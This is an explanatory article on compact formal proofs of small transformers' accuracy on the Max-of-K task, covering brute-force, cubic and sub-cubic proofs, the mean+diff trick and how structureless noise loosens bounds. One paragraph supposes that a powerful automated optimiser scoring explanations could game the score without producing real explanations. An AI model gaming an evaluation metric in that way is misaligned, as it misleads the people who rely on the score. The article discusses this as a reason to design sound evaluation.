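# Structureless noise as an obstacle to short proofs about small transformers

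## What a compact proof of a network's accuracy is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on examples. People usually test a trained network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting how often the output is right. Formal verification is stricter, because it requires a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated specification. If a network has only finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them and counting the right outputs proves its accuracy, but this takes far too much computation for all but the smallest networks. A compact proof is a guarantee about one particular trained network, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of its inputs", that takes much less work to check than running the network on every input.

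The idea in this form comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues' *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proposed shortening the proof by using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. They tried this on small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) trained on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K input numbers. Earlier verification work on neural networks tended to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input don't change the output, while learning theory tended to bound the results of a training procedure, whatever weights it produced. A compact proof concerns the specific weights of a trained network and covers a whole distribution of inputs.

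A random sample of a few thousand inputs gives a decent estimate of a network's accuracy with very little computation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who led the work, gave the podcast host Filan two reasons to prove a bound anyway. The first is that if a network behaves very badly on a small set of inputs that is hard to find, a sample will probably miss it, while a proof has to account for it. Filan objected that a bound on average accuracy is then the wrong thing to prove, because an average barely moves when one input in a billion goes wrong. Gross answered that these proofs split the inputs into cases and bound the worst outcome in each, so one can give the dangerous cases as much weight as one likes without changing the method, though the bounds might get much worse. The second reason is that proofs can help grade explanations of networks, which requires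 a measure of how good a proof is.

### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the network, $\mathbf{t}$ for an input and $l$ for its correct label. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over such pairs, and let $f$ be a function that scores the network's output against the label. The theorem has the form

$$\bar{s} \;=\; \sum_{(l,\mathbf{t})} \mathcal{D}(l,\mathbf{t}) \cdot f\big(l,\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t})\big) \;\ge\; b.$$

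The sum runs over all pairs of a label and an input, and $\mathcal{D}(l,\mathbf{t})$ is the probability of each pair. So $\bar{s}$ is the network's true average score, and $b$ is the bound that the proof establishes. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{s}$ is the accuracy. Gross and colleagues use this $f$ and a uniform $\mathcal{D}$, so every possible input counts equally. Other choices of $f$ and $\mathcal{D}$ also work. Changing the input distribution changes the weight of each case, but the bound may be poor if most of the probability falls on inputs to which the proof devotes little work.

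The proof has two parts. The first is a program $C$, the certificate computation, which takes in a set of weights and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument $Q$ that this number is never too high:

$$\text{for every network } \mathcal{M}',\quad C(\mathcal{M}') \le \bar{s}(\mathcal{M}').$$

Here $\bar{s}(\mathcal{M}')$ is the true average score of the network $\mathcal{M}'$. The argument has to be made only once because it covers every network of the given architecture, including badly trained ones, for which $C$ returns a low number. The second part is a record, or trace, of running $C$ on the weights of $\mathcal{M}$. The output of that run is the bound, $b = C(\mathcal{M})$.

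*Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of talk slides from the Topos Institute, gives the simplest certificate computation in a few lines of Python. The program runs the network on every possible input sequence and returns the fraction that the network answers correctly. The result is a valid bound because it is the accuracy itself, and the slides leave this step as an exercise. The other step, that the program returns 0.9973 for this network, holds "by computation". Most of the proof's length is in the trace, which contains every arithmetic operation of the run. Any reasonable argument that the bound is valid takes a line or a few pages, much less than even the list of the network's weights. Gross and colleagues therefore take the length of the trace as the length of the proof.

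They leave rounding errors to future work. The argument $Q$ concerns exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so a complete proof would also have to bound these errors. They expect existing methods to be able to do this.

### Proof length, tightness and the linear baseline

Proof length means the work needed to check a proof, not to find it. Gross told Filan that the time someone spends studying the network does not count, and neither does the search for helpful data to include in the proof. Only the work of reading and verifying that data counts. For example, if a certificate computation uses a decomposition of a matrix, Gross and colleagues count the work of confirming that the pieces have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix, but not the work of running the algorithm that produced them.

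A proof's length has two measures. One is asymptotic complexity, which describes how the amount of computation grows with the size of the network and its input, ignoring constant factors. A complexity of $\mathcal{O}(v^2 d)$ grows with the square of $v$ and in proportion to $d$. The other is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. The quality of the result is measured by tightness, the ratio $b/\bar{s}$ of the proven bound to the true accuracy. A proven bound of 70% for a network whose true accuracy is 99.9% has a tightness of about 0.70.

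Running the network on every input gives the tightest possible bound, $b = \bar{s}$. If an input is a sequence of $k$ tokens (the units that a transformer reads, here whole numbers) from a vocabulary of $v$, there are $v^k$ inputs, and each additional token multiplies the length of this brute-force proof by $v$ or more. With 64 possible tokens, there are about 16.8 million sequences of four, which a computer can easily run through, but about $10^{36}$ sequences of twenty. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which needs no computation and is true of any network. Such an uninformative bound is called vacuous.

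Between these extremes is a range of proofs that require no understanding of the network. Checking that the network gets every input in one half of the dataset right proves that its accuracy is at least 50%, whatever happens on the other half. In general, with $N$ inputs, verifying $m$ right answers proves a bound of $m/N$, so the bound grows in proportion to the work until it reaches the true accuracy. The network does not have to be perfect, because whoever writes the proof can pick inputs that it gets right, and searching does not count toward the proof's length.

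An explanation of the network has to beat this linear baseline. With a thousandth of the brute-force computation, the baseline proves an accuracy of 0.1%, so a proof of 30% with the same amount of computation must exploit some regularity in the weights. For long inputs, the baseline is very low at any feasible amount of computation, so it is easy to beat. Coming close to the true accuracy is then the harder test, and the following sections are mostly about how far proofs fall short of it.

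Gross's second reason for wanting proofs is that their length and tightness can serve as a score for explanations. Optimising an automated system that explains networks requires a score, and a powerful optimiser will find any way to score well without producing an explanation. Gross's example to Filan was an early OpenAI project in which one language model wrote labels for the neurons of another; it is hard to say how far to trust such labels or how much they help. A test that measures only whether an explanation matches the network can also be gamed, since "the whole network" is an explanation that matches perfectly. Translated into a proof, that explanation is the brute-force run, which can be recognised by its length. A short, plausible but false explanation gives a loose bound. Gross said the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way to measure explanations, partly because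 proofs about networks are so hard to get.

### From an interpretation to a proof: pessimal ablation

An interpretation identifies some part of the network as responsible for its behavior and treats the rest as unimportant. The usual way to test this is ablation, which replaces the supposedly unimportant parts with something else and checks whether performance drops. Zero ablation sets them to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets them to their values on another, randomly drawn input. Each method measures the performance of an altered network, which does not bound the accuracy of the original.

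Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, in which one replaces the unexplained parts by the values that hurt performance most. Suppose that on input $\mathbf{t}$ the unexplained parts contribute some quantity $u(\mathbf{t})$, and that one can show that $u(\mathbf{t})$ always lies in a set $U$. Then

$$\text{score}\big(\text{explained part},\, u(\mathbf{t})\big) \;\ge\; \min_{u \in U}\ \text{score}\big(\text{explained part},\, u\big).$$

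The right-hand side no longer refers to the actual value $u(\mathbf{t})$, so nobody has to compute it for each input. The proof only requires that $u(\mathbf{t})$ is in $U$.

A transformer gives each possible answer a number, its logit, and outputs the answer with the highest one. Suppose that on a group of inputs the explained part alone puts the right answer 3 points ahead of every rival, and that the unexplained parts can change this lead by at most 2. The worst case is a lead of 1, so the network is right on the whole group. Now suppose the change is still never more than 2, but the tightest limit that can be proved with little computation is 5. The proof must then allow for a deficit of 2, so it has to count the entire group as wrong. The network is the same in both cases, with only the provable limit differing, and zero, mean and resample ablation would each leave the right answer ahead.

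Doing this separately for each input would save no computation, so the proof groups inputs together and works out a worst case for each group. Gross and colleagues do this with what they call relaxations, which enlarge the set of real inputs to include some impossible ones, such as a sequence whose positional effects all come from whichever position does the most harm. They then prove by hand that if the network does well enough on a few extreme members of the enlarged set, it does so on all of them, so the certificate computation has to check only the extremes. The resulting bound is less tight, because the worst member of the enlarged set may be an input that could never occur.

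This is a higher standard than interpretability researchers normally try to meet. In his conversation with Filan, Gross compared it to explaining how a person grows. An ordinary explanation describes the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to consider every poison that might kill the person, including those lethal in tiny doses, and show that no molecule in the body acts like any of them.

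### The linear algebra behind the bounds

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying an $n \times m$ matrix by an $m \times p$ matrix produces $np$ entries, each a sum of $m$ products, so it takes about $nmp$ multiplications. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the vocabulary size $v$ is 64 and the width $d$, the length of the vectors inside the network, is 32. Multiplying a $v \times d$ matrix by a $d \times v$ matrix takes $v^2 d$, or 131,072 multiplications, while the two matrices contain 4,096 numbers. Multiplying them therefore takes 32 times as many operations as reading each number once.

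That is not much computation, and Gross agreed with Filan that even for a big network it seems small next to running every input. The problem is harder when there are nonlinear operations between the matrices, because there is no longer a single product to compute. One then has to consider how the nonlinear steps might interact, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input. Small attention-only networks let one study the problem while still being able to compute the exact answer for comparison.

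To avoid a multiplication one needs a summary of a matrix that is cheap to handle. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 w_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 w_2^T + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

in which each $u_i$ is a column of length 1, each $w_i^T$ is a row of length 1, and different columns (and different rows) are perpendicular to each other. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. The largest, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. Keeping only the first term gives the rank-one approximation, one column times one row, which captures the largest pattern in the matrix. It is also much cheaper to work with, since multiplying it by a further matrix involves only the row. If $\sigma_1$ is hundreds of times larger than $\sigma_2$, the rank-one approximation is nearly the whole matrix, and what it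 leaves out can stretch a vector by at most $\sigma_2$.

Three inequalities turn this into bounds. Two entries in the same row of $M$ differ by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_1(M)$, because their difference is an entry of $Mv$, where $v$ contains a 1, a $-1$ and zeros, and so has length $\sqrt{2}$. For a product, $\sigma_1(AB) \le \sigma_1(A)\,\sigma_1(B)$, which bounds the size of $AB$ without computing it. The triangle inequality, $|x + y| \le |x| + |y|$, lets one add up bounds on separate errors. All three always hold, but they are often far from exact. The second is exact only if $B$ maps a vector it stretches most to a direction that $A$ stretches most, and the third only if $x$ and $y$ do not have opposite signs.

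### Structureless noise

Structureless noise is the part of a trained network's weights that the interpretation doesn't explain and in which nobody has found a pattern. It is small but not zero. Some of it may later turn out to be a mechanism that the interpretation missed, so the name describes what people currently know as much as it describes the weights.

Noise can weaken a proof even when it has little effect on the network's output. Suppose a row of leftover weights $(0.5, -0.4, 0.3, 0.6)$ is multiplied by a column $(0.5, 0.5, -0.6, 0.3)$. The four products are $0.25$, $-0.20$, $-0.18$ and $0.18$, which nearly cancel to give a sum of $0.05$. If only the sizes of the products are known, and not their signs, the triangle inequality gives an upper bound of $0.81$. A bound that takes less computation multiplies the sum of the sizes in the row, $1.8$, by the largest size in the column, $0.6$,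 to give $1.08$. Suppose the explained part of the network puts the right answer ahead by $0.9$. The actual noise is too small to change the answer, and the bound of $0.81$ is just tight enough to prove this. With the bound of $1.08$, the proof has to count the input as wrong.

For a single row and column, one would just do the sum. But a table with 64 rows and 64 columns has 4,096 such sums, while the quicker method needs only one number for each row of the first matrix and one for the second matrix as a whole. Because of noise, a proof must either do the full multiplication or accept a worst case that does not happen.

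The gap between worst-case and typical error grows as more matrices are multiplied together. If $n$ terms of equal size have random signs, their sum is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term, while the worst case is $n$ times. For two matrices of inner width 32, the worst case is therefore about 6 times the typical one. In a product of four such matrices, each entry is a sum of $32^3$ terms, and the factor is about 180. Replacing each of the four matrices by an approximation plus an error and expanding the product also gives fifteen terms that contain at least one error. Unless we know how these terms are related, the triangle inequality adds their worst cases together. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer, though in practice they don't.

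## Max-of-K: from checking every input to sub-cubic proofs

Gross and colleagues presented their Max-of-K study at NeurIPS in 2024. They chose an easy task because very few large programs have ever been formally proved correct, and they first wanted to know whether a compact proof of a network's accuracy is possible at all. In their main experiment, each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Four is the longest length at which they could still run the brute-force proof and compare every shorter proof with the exact accuracy.

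Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks of the same design from different random seeds. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones, which took under an hour on one processor core. On average the networks get 99.92% of all sequences right, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between networks. The researchers reverse-engineered one network and then checked with summary statistics that the same description fits all 151. They also wrote 102 proof strategies, each with its own certificate computation, ran every strategy on every network and averaged the bounds.

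### Three paths through the network

Each network is a transformer with one layer and about 8,300 weights. It first converts every token into a vector of 32 numbers and adds another vector that depends on the token's position in the sequence. An attention head then collects information from all four positions into the last one. The head gives each position $i$ a score $a_i$, which depends on the last token in the sequence (the query token) and on the token at position $i$ (the key token). A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

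$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_1}+e^{a_2}+e^{a_3}+e^{a_4}}.$$

The head takes a weighted sum of the four positions' contributions. The network adds the last token's original vector to this sum and computes its logits from the result. These networks lack the layers of nonlinear neurons found in most transformers, so softmax is their only nonlinear step.

Everything else is addition and matrix multiplication. One can therefore multiply the weights together in advance and write the network as

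$$\text{logits} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\,\big(W_{t_i} + p_i\big) + Z_q, \qquad a_i = A_{q,t_i} + r_{q,i},$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $q$ is the last token. $A$ is the attention-score matrix, scaled as the network scales it before the softmax. Its entry $A_{q,t}$ tells how strongly the query token $q$ attends to the key token $t$. $W$ is the copying matrix, and its row $W_t$ lists how attending to token $t$ changes each of the 64 logits. $Z$ is the direct-path matrix, whose row $Z_q$ lists what the last token adds to the logits without passing through attention. All three have 64 rows and 64 columns. The remaining terms, $r$ and $p$, are small tables of 256 entries each for the effects of position on the attention scores and on the logits.

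There are three paths from the input to the output. The attention scores determine which tokens the head attends to, the copying matrix determines how those tokens affect the output, and the direct path bypasses the head. None of the five tables depends on the input, so a program needs to compute each only once.

### The algorithm that the networks learned

The networks find the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and then copying whatever they attend to.

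Before scaling, the attention-score matrix has a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second-largest of about 13. The ratio of the two averages 620 over the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 130, so the matrix is very nearly one column times one row. The column has one entry per query token, and all its entries are close to 1/8, the value they would have if the query token made no difference. The row has one entry per key token, and its entries rise steadily with the key token. After scaling, the score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the key token. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it.

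In the sequence 10, 47, 50, 20, the number 47 gets about 2.5% ($1/3.4^3$) as much attention as 50, and the other two get practically none, so about 98% of the attention goes to 50. The sequence 49, 49, 50, 49 is harder, because each 49 gets 29% as much attention as the 50, which leaves the 50 with only about 53% of the total.

The copying matrix has large entries on its diagonal, so attending to a number raises that number's logit. A diagonal entry is on average 21.7 higher than the other entries in its row. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, because their diagonal entry is often not the largest in its row. This rarely matters, because such a number is the maximum only if all four numbers are this small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000.

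The remaining parts contribute little. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. In the network they examined most closely, the entries of the direct-path matrix are about 20 times smaller than a typical difference in the copying matrix. These entries give a slight advantage to larger numbers in general and to the last token.

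These observations don't prove anything about accuracy, but they suggest which inputs a proof can treat together.

### Brute force and the cubic proof

The length of the brute-force proof grows as $\mathcal{O}(v^{k+1}kd)$ for vocabulary size $v$, sequence length $k$ and width $d$. Gross and colleagues estimate it at $2^{47}$ FLOPs, about 140 trillion. The proof's bound equals the true accuracy, which is 0.9992 on average.

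The cubic proof is named for the factor $v^3$ in its computational complexity. It tests the network only on what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other token smaller than the maximum. Showing that this is enough requires an argument that connects arbitrary sequences to pure ones.

Fix a wrong answer $w$ and let $m$ be the true maximum. Attending to token $t$ changes the lead of $w$ over $m$ by $u_t = W_{t,w} - W_{t,m}$. Leaving position aside, the head's total contribution to this lead is a weighted average,

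$$L = \frac{\sum_i u_{t_i} e^{a_{t_i}}}{\sum_i e^{a_{t_i}}}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention score of token $t$. The network is right if, for every $w$, $L$ plus the direct path's contribution is negative. Assuming that all the attention goes to the worst token is valid, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. But the bound then drops to 0%, because this assumption allows for the maximum getting no attention.

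A better argument changes the tokens and lets the attention change with them. Suppose that two positions hold the tokens $x$ and $y$, both smaller than the maximum, and that the other positions contribute $N$ to the numerator of $L$ and $M$ to its denominator. Then

$$L(x,y) = \frac{u_x e^{a_x} + u_y e^{a_y} + N}{e^{a_x} + e^{a_y} + M}, \qquad L(x,x) = \frac{2u_x e^{a_x} + N}{2e^{a_x} + M}, \qquad L(y,y) = \frac{2u_y e^{a_y} + N}{2e^{a_y} + M}.$$

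Adding the numerators of $L(x,x)$ and $L(y,y)$, and adding their denominators, gives $L(x,y)$ with both parts doubled. A fraction built this way from two fractions with positive denominators lies between them, so $L(x,y)$ is at most the larger of $L(x,x)$ and $L(y,y)$. For at least one of the two tokens, then, replacing it with a copy of the other makes the lead of $w$ at least as large. Repeating this step ends in a pure sequence. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity and prove a version that includes the effects of position.

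For example, the sequence 12, 40, 57, 30 has maximum 57 and last token 30. Its two neighbouring pure sequences are 12, 12, 57, 30 and 40, 40, 57, 30. For each possible wrong answer, at least one of these is at least as hard for the network as the original. If the network gets both right, it must also get the original right, so there is no need to run the network on the original.

The order of the tokens still matters slightly, because the positional terms are not exactly zero. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order always puts equal tokens next to each other in a ranking of positions by how much attention they attract. The program therefore tries only two orders, with the maximum in either the most attended or the least attended positions.

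The program then counts the sequences that the network is certain to get right. Take all sequences whose maximum is 57, whose last token is 30, and whose first three positions hold one 57 and two smaller numbers. Each smaller number can be anything from 0 to 56, so there are $3 \times 57^2 = 9{,}747$ such sequences. Suppose that 55 of the 57 possible smaller numbers pass the test. The network is then certain to be right on the $3 \times 55^2 = 9{,}075$ sequences whose two smaller numbers both pass. The program has to count the other 672 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

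There are about 87,000 combinations of a maximum, a last token and a smaller third token, compared with 16.8 million sequences. The program computes the five tables once, and each test then needs little more than a softmax over four numbers. The whole computation is $\mathcal{O}(v^3k^2)$ and takes about $2^{25}$ FLOPs, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force. The average accuracy bound is 0.9531, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. Using the same amount of computation to check individual inputs, the linear baseline, would give a bound of about 0.00002%.

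The proof loses almost five percentage points because it combines worst cases that can't all happen together. It assumes the worst order of tokens and takes the worst positional effect separately from everything else. It also picks the most harmful wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each attended token. It may therefore add one term's advantage for the wrong answer 12 to another term's advantage for 40, although a single wrong answer would need both advantages to beat the correct one.

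### The sub-cubic proof: numbers well below the maximum

With 64 tokens, $v^3$ is only 262,144, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would be about $10^{14}$, which is a reason to look for a sub-cubic proof. Such a proof can't loop over all triples of tokens or do an operation of size $v$ for each pair.

The learned algorithm suggests how to eliminate the third token. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied in detail, attending to the maximum typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every other, while attending to a smaller number can put some wrong answer ahead by about 43 points. But attention falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step below the maximum. Relative to the weight on the maximum, the harm from the number just below it is therefore about $43/3.4 \approx 13$ points. For a number 3 below the maximum it is about 1.1, and for a number 4 below, about 0.3.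 So the exact value of a smaller number matters only if it is very close to the maximum.

For a given maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens, the sub-cubic proof considers all sequences in which every smaller token is at least some gap $g$ below the maximum, and tests a single worst case for the whole set. The worst case assumes that the smaller tokens all draw as much attention as the most attended of them could, and that each harms the right answer as much as the most harmful of them could. These may be two different tokens, so the worst case need not correspond to any real sequence. If the right answer still scores highest, the program counts the model as correct on the whole set. There are only 2,080 possible pairs of a maximum and a last token, each with a few possible counts of smaller tokens.

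The proof needs a good gap for each combination, and the obvious way to search for the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. The search doesn't lengthen the proof, which includes only the finished table of gaps and a check that they are large enough. Most of the gaps are between 1 and 5. The proof does not cover any sequence with a smaller number inside the gap, and in the closely studied network these make up about 6.9% of all sequences. Gross and colleagues outlined a way to recover some of them but did not implement it.

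The cubic proof also uses $v^3$ operations to compare the contribution of the copying matrix with that of the direct path, for each maximum, last token and one of 64 possible answers. The sub-cubic proof handles the two contributions separately. For each last token, it first finds the largest advantage the direct path could give any answer over any other. This takes one pass through the direct-path matrix and gives one number per token, which the program adds to the worst case from attention.

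In its plain form, this proof gives an average bound of 0.349, with a standard deviation of 0.080. Its complexity is $\mathcal{O}(v^2k^2 + v^2d)$, and it takes about $2^{21}$ FLOPs, one-sixteenth as many as the cubic proof.

### The mean+diff trick

A better way of adding two worst cases recovers most of the lost accuracy. Suppose, to simplify, that the right answer's lead over a wrong answer is the sum of two numbers. One comes from the direct path and depends on the last token and the wrong answer. The other comes from copying and depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. Here is an invented example with three wrong answers, two possible last tokens and two possible maximums.

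| Contribution to the right answer's lead over | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last token 1 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Direct path, last token 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two last tokens | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Copying, maximum 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Copying, maximum 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Checking all twelve combinations of a last token, a maximum and a wrong answer shows that the smallest possible lead is 2, so the right answer always scores highest.

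Taking the two worst cases separately avoids trying the combinations. The smallest direct-path entry is −4 and the smallest copying entry is 0, which gives a lower bound of −4, so the proof would have to count all these inputs as wrong. But the −4 is for answer A and the 0 is for answer C, and no single wrong answer has both.

The mean+diff trick first adds the average direct-path row to each copying row, pairing entries for the same wrong answer. The sums are 3, 3, 3 for maximum 1 and 4, 2, 2 for maximum 2, so the smallest is 2. The trick then adds the worst error from using the average. The direct-path entries differ from their average by −1 and +1 for answer A and by 0 for B and C, so the worst error is −1. The lower bound is $2 - 1 = 1$. This is less than the true value of 2 but still positive, so the proof can count every input as correct.

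In general, for a function $f$ of $x$ and $y$ and a function $g$ of $y$ and $z$,

$$\min_{x,y,z}\big[f(x,y) + g(y,z)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\big[\bar f(y) + g(y,z)\big] + \min_{x,y}\big[f(x,y) - \bar f(y)\big],$$

where $\bar f(y)$ is the average of $f(x,y)$ over $x$. The inequality holds for any $f$ and $g$, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantity and then minimises the two parts separately. The bound is good if $f$ depends mostly on $y$ and hardly on $x$. If $f$ varies a lot with $x$, it can be worse than the plain method. When each variable has 64 possible values, the right-hand side takes on the order of 12,000 operations, while trying all combinations takes 262,144.

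Gross and colleagues apply the trick by averaging over the last token, which serves as $x$. The average bound rises from 0.349 to 0.702, and the number of FLOPs, rounded to the nearest power of two, stays at $2^{21}$. The trick works here because the last token has little effect, as the interpretation suggested. They take this as evidence that proofs can also help understanding. Replacing every row of the direct-path matrix with the average row has little effect on the bound, so the direct path can't depend much on the last token. But the interpretation had already shown this, and they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

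The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the three large matrices. Further proofs avoid this for the attention scores and the direct path, and they make up most of the 102 strategies. Two of the 102 are the brute-force and cubic proofs. The other 100 are sub-cubic, and each combines one of ten ways of handling the attention scores, one of five ways of handling the direct path, and a choice of whether to use mean+diff at the end.

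### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues introduced unexplained dimensionality to measure how much understanding went into a proof, which the proof's length and tightness don't measure directly. It is the number of values one would still have to look up in the network if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were correct.

A proof treats some parts of the network as having a known structure and others as black boxes, which are tables of numbers with no assumed pattern. The unexplained dimensionality of the proof is the total count of numbers in these tables. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers contributes $64 \times 2 = 128$ dimensions.

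The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box that maps each of $64^4$ sequences to 64 logits, for a total of $64^5 = 2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof uses the fact that the network consists of five tables connected by a softmax. Three tables have 4,096 entries each and the two positional ones have 256 each, for a total of 12,800, and the nearest power of two is $2^{14}$. The sub-cubic proof leaves about $2^{13}$ numbers.

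| Proof | Cost | FLOPs | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $\mathcal{O}(v^{k+1}kd)$ | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $\mathcal{O}(v^3k^2)$ | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with mean+diff | $\mathcal{O}(v^2k^2 + v^2d)$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 ± 0.033 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | $\mathcal{O}(v^2k^2 + v^2d)$ | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 ± 0.080 | $2^{13}$ |

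Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. Most of it comes from the differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs as a group. The figures hardly differ among the sub-cubic proofs, which make up 100 of the 102 strategies. Their main variants all have between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$ unexplained dimensions and take between $2^{21}$ and $2^{22}$ FLOPs. Some of these variants leave fewer dimensions unexplained than the basic sub-cubic proof but take slightly more FLOPs.

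Unexplained dimensionality also doesn't test whether a proof's assumptions are true. A proof that wrongly treated the copying matrix as a perfect copying operation would have a low unexplained dimensionality, and the mistake would only show up in a loose bound. The measure therefore shows how much of the model a proof treats as understood, and the tightness of the bound is also needed to judge whether that understanding is accurate. The two proofs in the last rows of the table have the same length and the same unexplained dimensionality, yet one bound is twice the other.

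### More faithful interpretations and tighter bounds

An interpretation is faithful if it matches what the network really does. If proofs can be used to grade interpretations, a more faithful interpretation should give a tighter bound for the same proof length. This can be tested on the 151 networks, because the same interpretation fits some of them better than others. Some sub-cubic strategies replace the attention-score matrix with its rank-one approximation, in which only the size of the key token matters. The ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second largest measures how good this approximation is for a given network.

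Gross and colleagues plotted the tightness of the bound against this ratio, one strategy at a time, so that the length of the proof stayed fixed. The trend is positive. It is clearest for a strategy that limits the leftover part of the attention scores by means of its largest singular value, and there the best-fitting line is

$$\frac{b}{\bar s} = 0.00020\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2} + 0.44.$$

The fitted line gives a tightness of about 0.56 at the average ratio of 620 and 0.59 at a ratio of 750, one standard deviation higher. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks ($R^2 = 0.41$).

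This is modest support, because the strategy with the clearest trend uses the size of the leftover part in its calculation, and the largest singular value of that part is about the same as $\sigma_2$. A larger $\sigma_2$ therefore weakens the bound almost by construction, so a trend is unsurprising. The more informative finding is that the ratio leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The proof's worst cases also depend on the copying matrix and the direct path, which differ between networks and which the ratio doesn't measure.

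### Why more understanding goes with worse bounds overall

The relationship reverses when one pools all the strategies. The brute-force proof uses no understanding and has a perfect bound, the cubic proof uses some and has a bound of 95%, and the sub-cubic proof uses more and has a bound of 70%. Gross and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

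The proofs fall into classes that differ in length. People only need to understand a network to keep a proof about it short, so the shortest proofs use the most understanding. A short proof has to describe the network in fewer numbers, and unless the network's behaviour fits that description exactly, the proof has to assume the worst about the missing detail. Understanding the network partly makes up for this loss. At $2^{21}$ FLOPs, checking individual inputs would prove an accuracy of practically zero, while the plain sub-cubic proof reaches 35%, and using the observation that the last token hardly matters raises this to 70%.

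The comparison therefore doesn't count against interpretability, but it leaves open why the bound stops at 70% for a network whose accuracy is 99.9%. The interpretation may be incomplete, in which case longer study of the attention scores or the copying matrix would reveal a pattern that a proof could use. Gross and colleagues take the weak bounds as a sign of gaps in the understanding of these networks, and they expect better interpretability tools to improve the bounds. Alternatively, the missing detail may be structureless noise. Then there is no further pattern to find, and the proof can only be made tighter by making it longer.

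## Max-of-K: bounding what is left over in the weight matrices

The sub-cubic proof reaches its 70% by multiplying out all three large matrices, which takes on the order of $v^2d$ operations. With a large vocabulary, this is the longest part of the proof. Gross and colleagues also wrote proofs that skip the multiplication for the attention scores, the direct path or both, and work from the smaller matrices the network stores. These proofs have to bound the noise without computing it. The networks are small enough to multiply everything out afterwards and see how much each bound overshoots. Unless stated otherwise, the sizes of matrices below come from the network they examined most closely.

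### Peeling off the leading parts

Before scaling, the attention-score matrix is a product of four weight matrices:

$$S = E_q\,Q\,K^T\,\bar{E}^T.$$

$E_q$ has 64 rows and 32 columns, with one row for each possible last token. $\bar{E}$ has the same shape, with one row for each key token, and $Q$ and $K$ are both $32 \times 32$. The four matrices contain 6,144 numbers in total, and multiplying the matrices from left to right takes 262,144 multiplications.

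The first singular value of $S$ is just over 7,440 and the second is just under 15. A program can find and check both in on the order of $vd^2$ operations without writing out the 4,096 entries of $S$, because $S$ is a product of matrices with inner dimension 32. The simplest proof that needs little computation keeps the rank-one approximation and bounds the remainder by its largest singular value, which is the second singular value of $S$. Two entries in the same row of the remainder therefore differ by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 15 \approx 21$.

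In this network, each increase of 1 in the key token raises the score by about 6.9 before scaling, which divides all scores by $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. An uncertainty of 21 is therefore enough to cancel the difference in score between a number and the one three below it.

Gross and colleagues do better by removing the leading parts of each of the four matrices before multiplying. They split $E_q$ and $\bar{E}$ into two rank-one pieces and a leftover each, and $Q$ and $K$ into one rank-one piece and a leftover each. Expanding the product then gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ terms. Any product with a rank-one factor is itself one column times one row, which makes 35 of the terms cheap. The program passes single vectors through the small matrices and adds up the results in on the order of $v^2$ operations. Only one term consists entirely of leftovers:

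$$N = E_q'\,Q'\,K'^T\,\bar{E}'^T,$$

where the primes mark what remains of each matrix.

This step uses little of the interpretation. It relies on the leading pieces capturing nearly everything, but not on the scores rising steadily with the key token, because $v^2$ operations are enough to compute the 35 terms entry by entry. Gross and colleagues remark that an automated search for compact proofs could not be expected to find the steady rise, since a proof of this length doesn't need it.

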